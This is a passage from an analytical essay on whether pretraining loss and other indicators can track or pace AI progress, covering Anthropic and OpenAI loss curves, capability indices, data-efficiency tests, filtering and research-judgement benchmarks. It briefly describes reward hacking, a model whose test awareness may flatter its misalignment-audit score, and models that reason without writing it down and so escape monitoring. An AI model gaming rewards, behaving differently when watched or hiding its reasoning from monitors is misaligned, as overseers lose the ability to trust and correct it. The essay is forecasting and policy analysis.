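The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer replied to Pachocki in December by publishing the company's own losses. These are in different units and come from different text, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Anthropic's loss fell at about 0.020 a year over the first three years and 0.043 a year after that, roughly twice as fast. The comparison is rough because it depends on so few models.

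METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has been falling faster than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR says this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A change in OpenAI's tokenizer can't explain Anthropic's speedup, so there was probably a real change at both companies, and OpenAI's backlog may account for much of the rest of OpenAI's speedup.

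### Why loss doesn't measure sample efficiency

Better algorithms could have produced the fall in loss, but a lower loss alone doesn't show that a model learns more from the same text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer could lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 0.03 either by making it 3.7 times bigger or by training it on 4.0 times as much text. The two changes would look the same on a chart of loss against time, but only the bigger model would be more sample-efficient, because it could reach the original loss with 40% of the original text.

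Training text that resembles the test text would also lower the loss. OpenAI's test set consists of the company's own code, so a model trained on more code like it would do better on the test without learning more efficiently.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation. Anthropic has disclosed a little about this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Laws in California and New York start to treat a model as a frontier model at that threshold, so a regulator who relied on computation alone could miss some of the most capable models.

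A limit on computation does not determine how much text a model is trained on. With 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could train 560 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens or 5 trillion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. If the two models had the same loss, the larger would be nine times as sample-efficient. Outsiders would need to know the number of parameters, unique tokens and passes over those tokens to tell which case is closer to the truth.

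Comparing companies is harder still. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the experiment described earlier that separated better text from better recipes, Patel and Han (2026) couldn't use loss. They had trained their models on different collections of text, and a model tends to do well on text like its training data. They compared scores on ten benchmarks instead, although these were noisier.

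### Skill that loss doesn't register

Loss also reflects almost nothing that happens after pretraining. This is Anthropic's main objection in its reply (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss, in each company's own units | Capability score |
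|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while its loss hardly changed, and the three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of OpenAI's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

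Safety forecasters care most about the upper bound on what a model can do. Someone who tracked only the loss of OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 would have seen almost no change while reasoning models transformed mathematics and programming.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change. Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. Benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts text and on how well it uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, scores could have risen steadily throughout. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

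There may also be little to explain. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of these scales has equal units. It compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly, and the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. On this view, a bend in one curve but not another isn't necessarily a contradiction. The post adds that agreement isn't necessarily confirmation either, since two indices that share many benchmarks can both speed up because of a flaw in those benchmarks.

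The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the ECI trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people have attributed Anthropic's change to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was simply getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, the change is weaker evidence than many people think that agents will keep speeding up research.

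### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow AI development as well as to track it. Developers would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He acknowledges four difficulties: comparing companies, linking a loss to something people can act on, accounting for progress after pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

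Companies could also game a measure based on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero. Because the loss depends on the logarithm of that probability, it becomes infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that had switched to a different training objective for reasons of its own.

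Kaplan adds that companies could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted a worse capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

If companies now have any incentive to distort the losses they publish for their models, it is to make them look lower. A limit based on loss would give companies a reason to make them look higher, so loss might become a less reliable indicator just when people had started to depend on it.

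Kaplan also worries that a limit could push developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to a small pretrained model. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people wanted. In Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest recent model, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2, its largest, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score.

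OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is probably the most specific danger that loss helps to forecast. Kaplan accepts the finding but hopes that the AI systems used as monitors will improve along with the models they monitor.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favour a limit, though less than some alternatives. Their main reservation is that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. If someone then broke or relaxed it, capability could jump as developers applied the accumulated discoveries. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a constant loss would be no reassurance about automated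 AI research.

### Measuring learning directly

The obvious repair is to fix the text, as the Slowrun contest does, so that a developer can report:

data saving = tokens the old method needs / tokens the new method needs, for the same loss

The best published result on Slowrun is a 12.9-fold saving in data, with 100 million tokens. The measure passes the learning test because every model starts from random parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can check the result. Entrants might tune their methods to one small collection of text, but an organiser could rank the methods on text the entrants had never seen.

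The weakness of this measure is that a result at one scale may not hold at a larger one. A method that needs a tenth of the usual data at 100 million tokens may need half at a trillion, or save nothing. Measuring at three scales, say 100 million, 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, would be much more informative than measuring at one, because it would show whether the saving shrinks as the dataset grows. Only companies can afford the largest test. They might be willing to publish the result, since it reveals how good a method is without revealing how it works.

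This indicator could also give early warning, because a company would probably try a new learning method on small datasets before risking a full training run on it. If the method needed less data at all three sizes, that would directly weaken premise 2, and the dangers for which data is scarce would arrive sooner.

#### Actions in unfamiliar games

By counting actions, ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring sample efficiency itself, and outsiders run the test and keep most of the games hidden.

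However, the games gave little warning. Scores rose from almost zero to nearly perfect within six months, and GPT-6 Astra, which mastered the games, could also break into AISI's hardest network, so the two abilities arrived together. The test can now register almost no further improvement. METR has a similar problem with its own tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

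A more useful successor test would take days rather than minutes to learn and would include opponents who change their methods. These conditions would be closer to the situations in which slow learning still offers some protection. Designers would also need to limit or report how much the model reasons between moves, since a model can take few actions and still use a great deal of computation.

#### The cost of one more skill

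For many of the remaining dangers, the most informative number would be how much expert time or practice a trained model needs to learn a skill that its training data doesn't cover. Nobody publishes this number, though developers must have a rough idea of it because they pay the experts.

Spending on training data is visible from outside, but it is a bad substitute for measuring sample efficiency. If the cost of teaching a model a skill falls by half and the developer then teaches four times as many skills, its spending doubles even though its models have become twice as efficient.

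An independent evaluator could get round this with an invented skill. It might write accounting rules for an imaginary company, teach them to several people, and then give a developer increasing amounts of the same lessons until its model matched the people. The result would be measured in hours of teaching, which are easy to compare between companies. No developer could have trained on the rules beforehand, provided the evaluator wrote a new set for each test. Written rules would be an easier case than manual work, so a second version should use a skill that people learn mainly by watching and practising.

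#### Restoring what a filter removed

Developers who remove dangerous material from training data need to know how easily someone could teach it to the model later. An evaluator can train the filtered model on text about the missing subject and record how much text it needs to regain the ability. This test measures learning directly, and outsiders can run it without the developer's help if the model's parameters are public. If the subject is too dangerous to use, the evaluator can substitute a harmless one, such as a branch of ordinary medicine.

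Filtering held up much better in the small biology models described earlier than in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so one number can't cover all subjects. A developer can also make filtering look more effective than it is by making a weak attempt at retraining and reporting that it failed. The result would be more believable if independent testers did the retraining with a budget stated in advance. If a large model learned the missing biology from far less text than the small models were retrained on without learning it, forecasters should stop counting on filters to delay the misuse of open models.

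### Research with few experiments

The WeirdML test, in which a model writes machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, bears on whether AI systems could run AI research. Its second version allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so a model can't succeed by trying hundreds of variations.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, analysed the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, an index of mathematics, and WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the results of the following months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration.

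To put models on a common scale, Epoch assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, raising the ability from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% to 88%. As the Effective Altruism Forum post objects, nothing guarantees that those two steps are equal gains in ability. A straight line on this scale is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

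The WeirdML result fits the idea that recent progress depended on large amounts of practice. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where such practice is easiest to provide. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on working with so few attempts. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration. The analysis also came out before most of the changes of 2026, including the jump on ARC-AGI-3. And the five-attempt limit restricts what a model can learn during the test but not what it already knows about machine learning, so WeirdML measures both.

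*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) more directly tests research judgement, which Forethought considers the hardest ability to teach because so little data records it. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. Models with better judgement therefore need less computation to reach a result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI matched the experts' best attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

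This is a form of sample efficiency in which the sample is an experiment. How much it could speed up research depends on how much experiments limit progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

research speed ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computation<sup>0.45</sup>

If choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times the computation, it makes research about 45% faster. If the doubling continued for another year, the efficiency factor would be about five. Both numbers assume that eight small tasks represent the work of a leading laboratory, which nobody has shown. Developers can also train on tasks like these, and eight tasks are too few for a trend to stay reliable for long.

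Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's related estimate that 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research was due to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased its research computation at the same time to keep up with its faster researchers, which would put AI's share below half. A forecaster estimating how fast research could become without people needs to know both the speed of research and the computation used for it.

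Outsiders can't easily get those numbers. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies to test models before release. That would help with every indicator here, since a company's best internal model can be well ahead of anything outsiders can test.

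### Changes that should move a forecast

The table gives a different warning sign for each danger. The thresholds are judgements, chosen so that ordinary progress or a little training on similar tests wouldn't cross them.

| Indicator | Danger it bears on | Latest value | Change that should bring a forecast forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Models that reason without writing it down, and so escape monitoring | OpenAI 0.732, Anthropic 0.225, in different units | OpenAI's loss well below 0.675 by November 2027 |
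| Loss on fixed text | Harms for which little data exists, such as those that need laboratory skill | 12.9-fold saving on 100 million tokens | A tenfold saving on a trillion tokens |
| Actions in new games | Acting alone in an unfamiliar network or organisation | About half the human baseline, in games that take minutes | Human efficiency in games that take days, against opponents who adapt |
| Expert hours per new skill | Harmful skills that people rarely write down | Unpublished | One expert's lessons are enough for a skill missing from the training data |
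| Text needed to undo filtering | Misuse of open models in biology | Small models still resist after 300 million tokens | A large model recovers after a tenth as much |
| WeirdML | AI research where few attempts are possible | No acceleration by April 2026 | A clear acceleration without training on similar tasks |
| TasteVal | AI research without human control | 2.3 times the best human attempts, doubling every three months | A similar lead on new tasks and full-size experiments |
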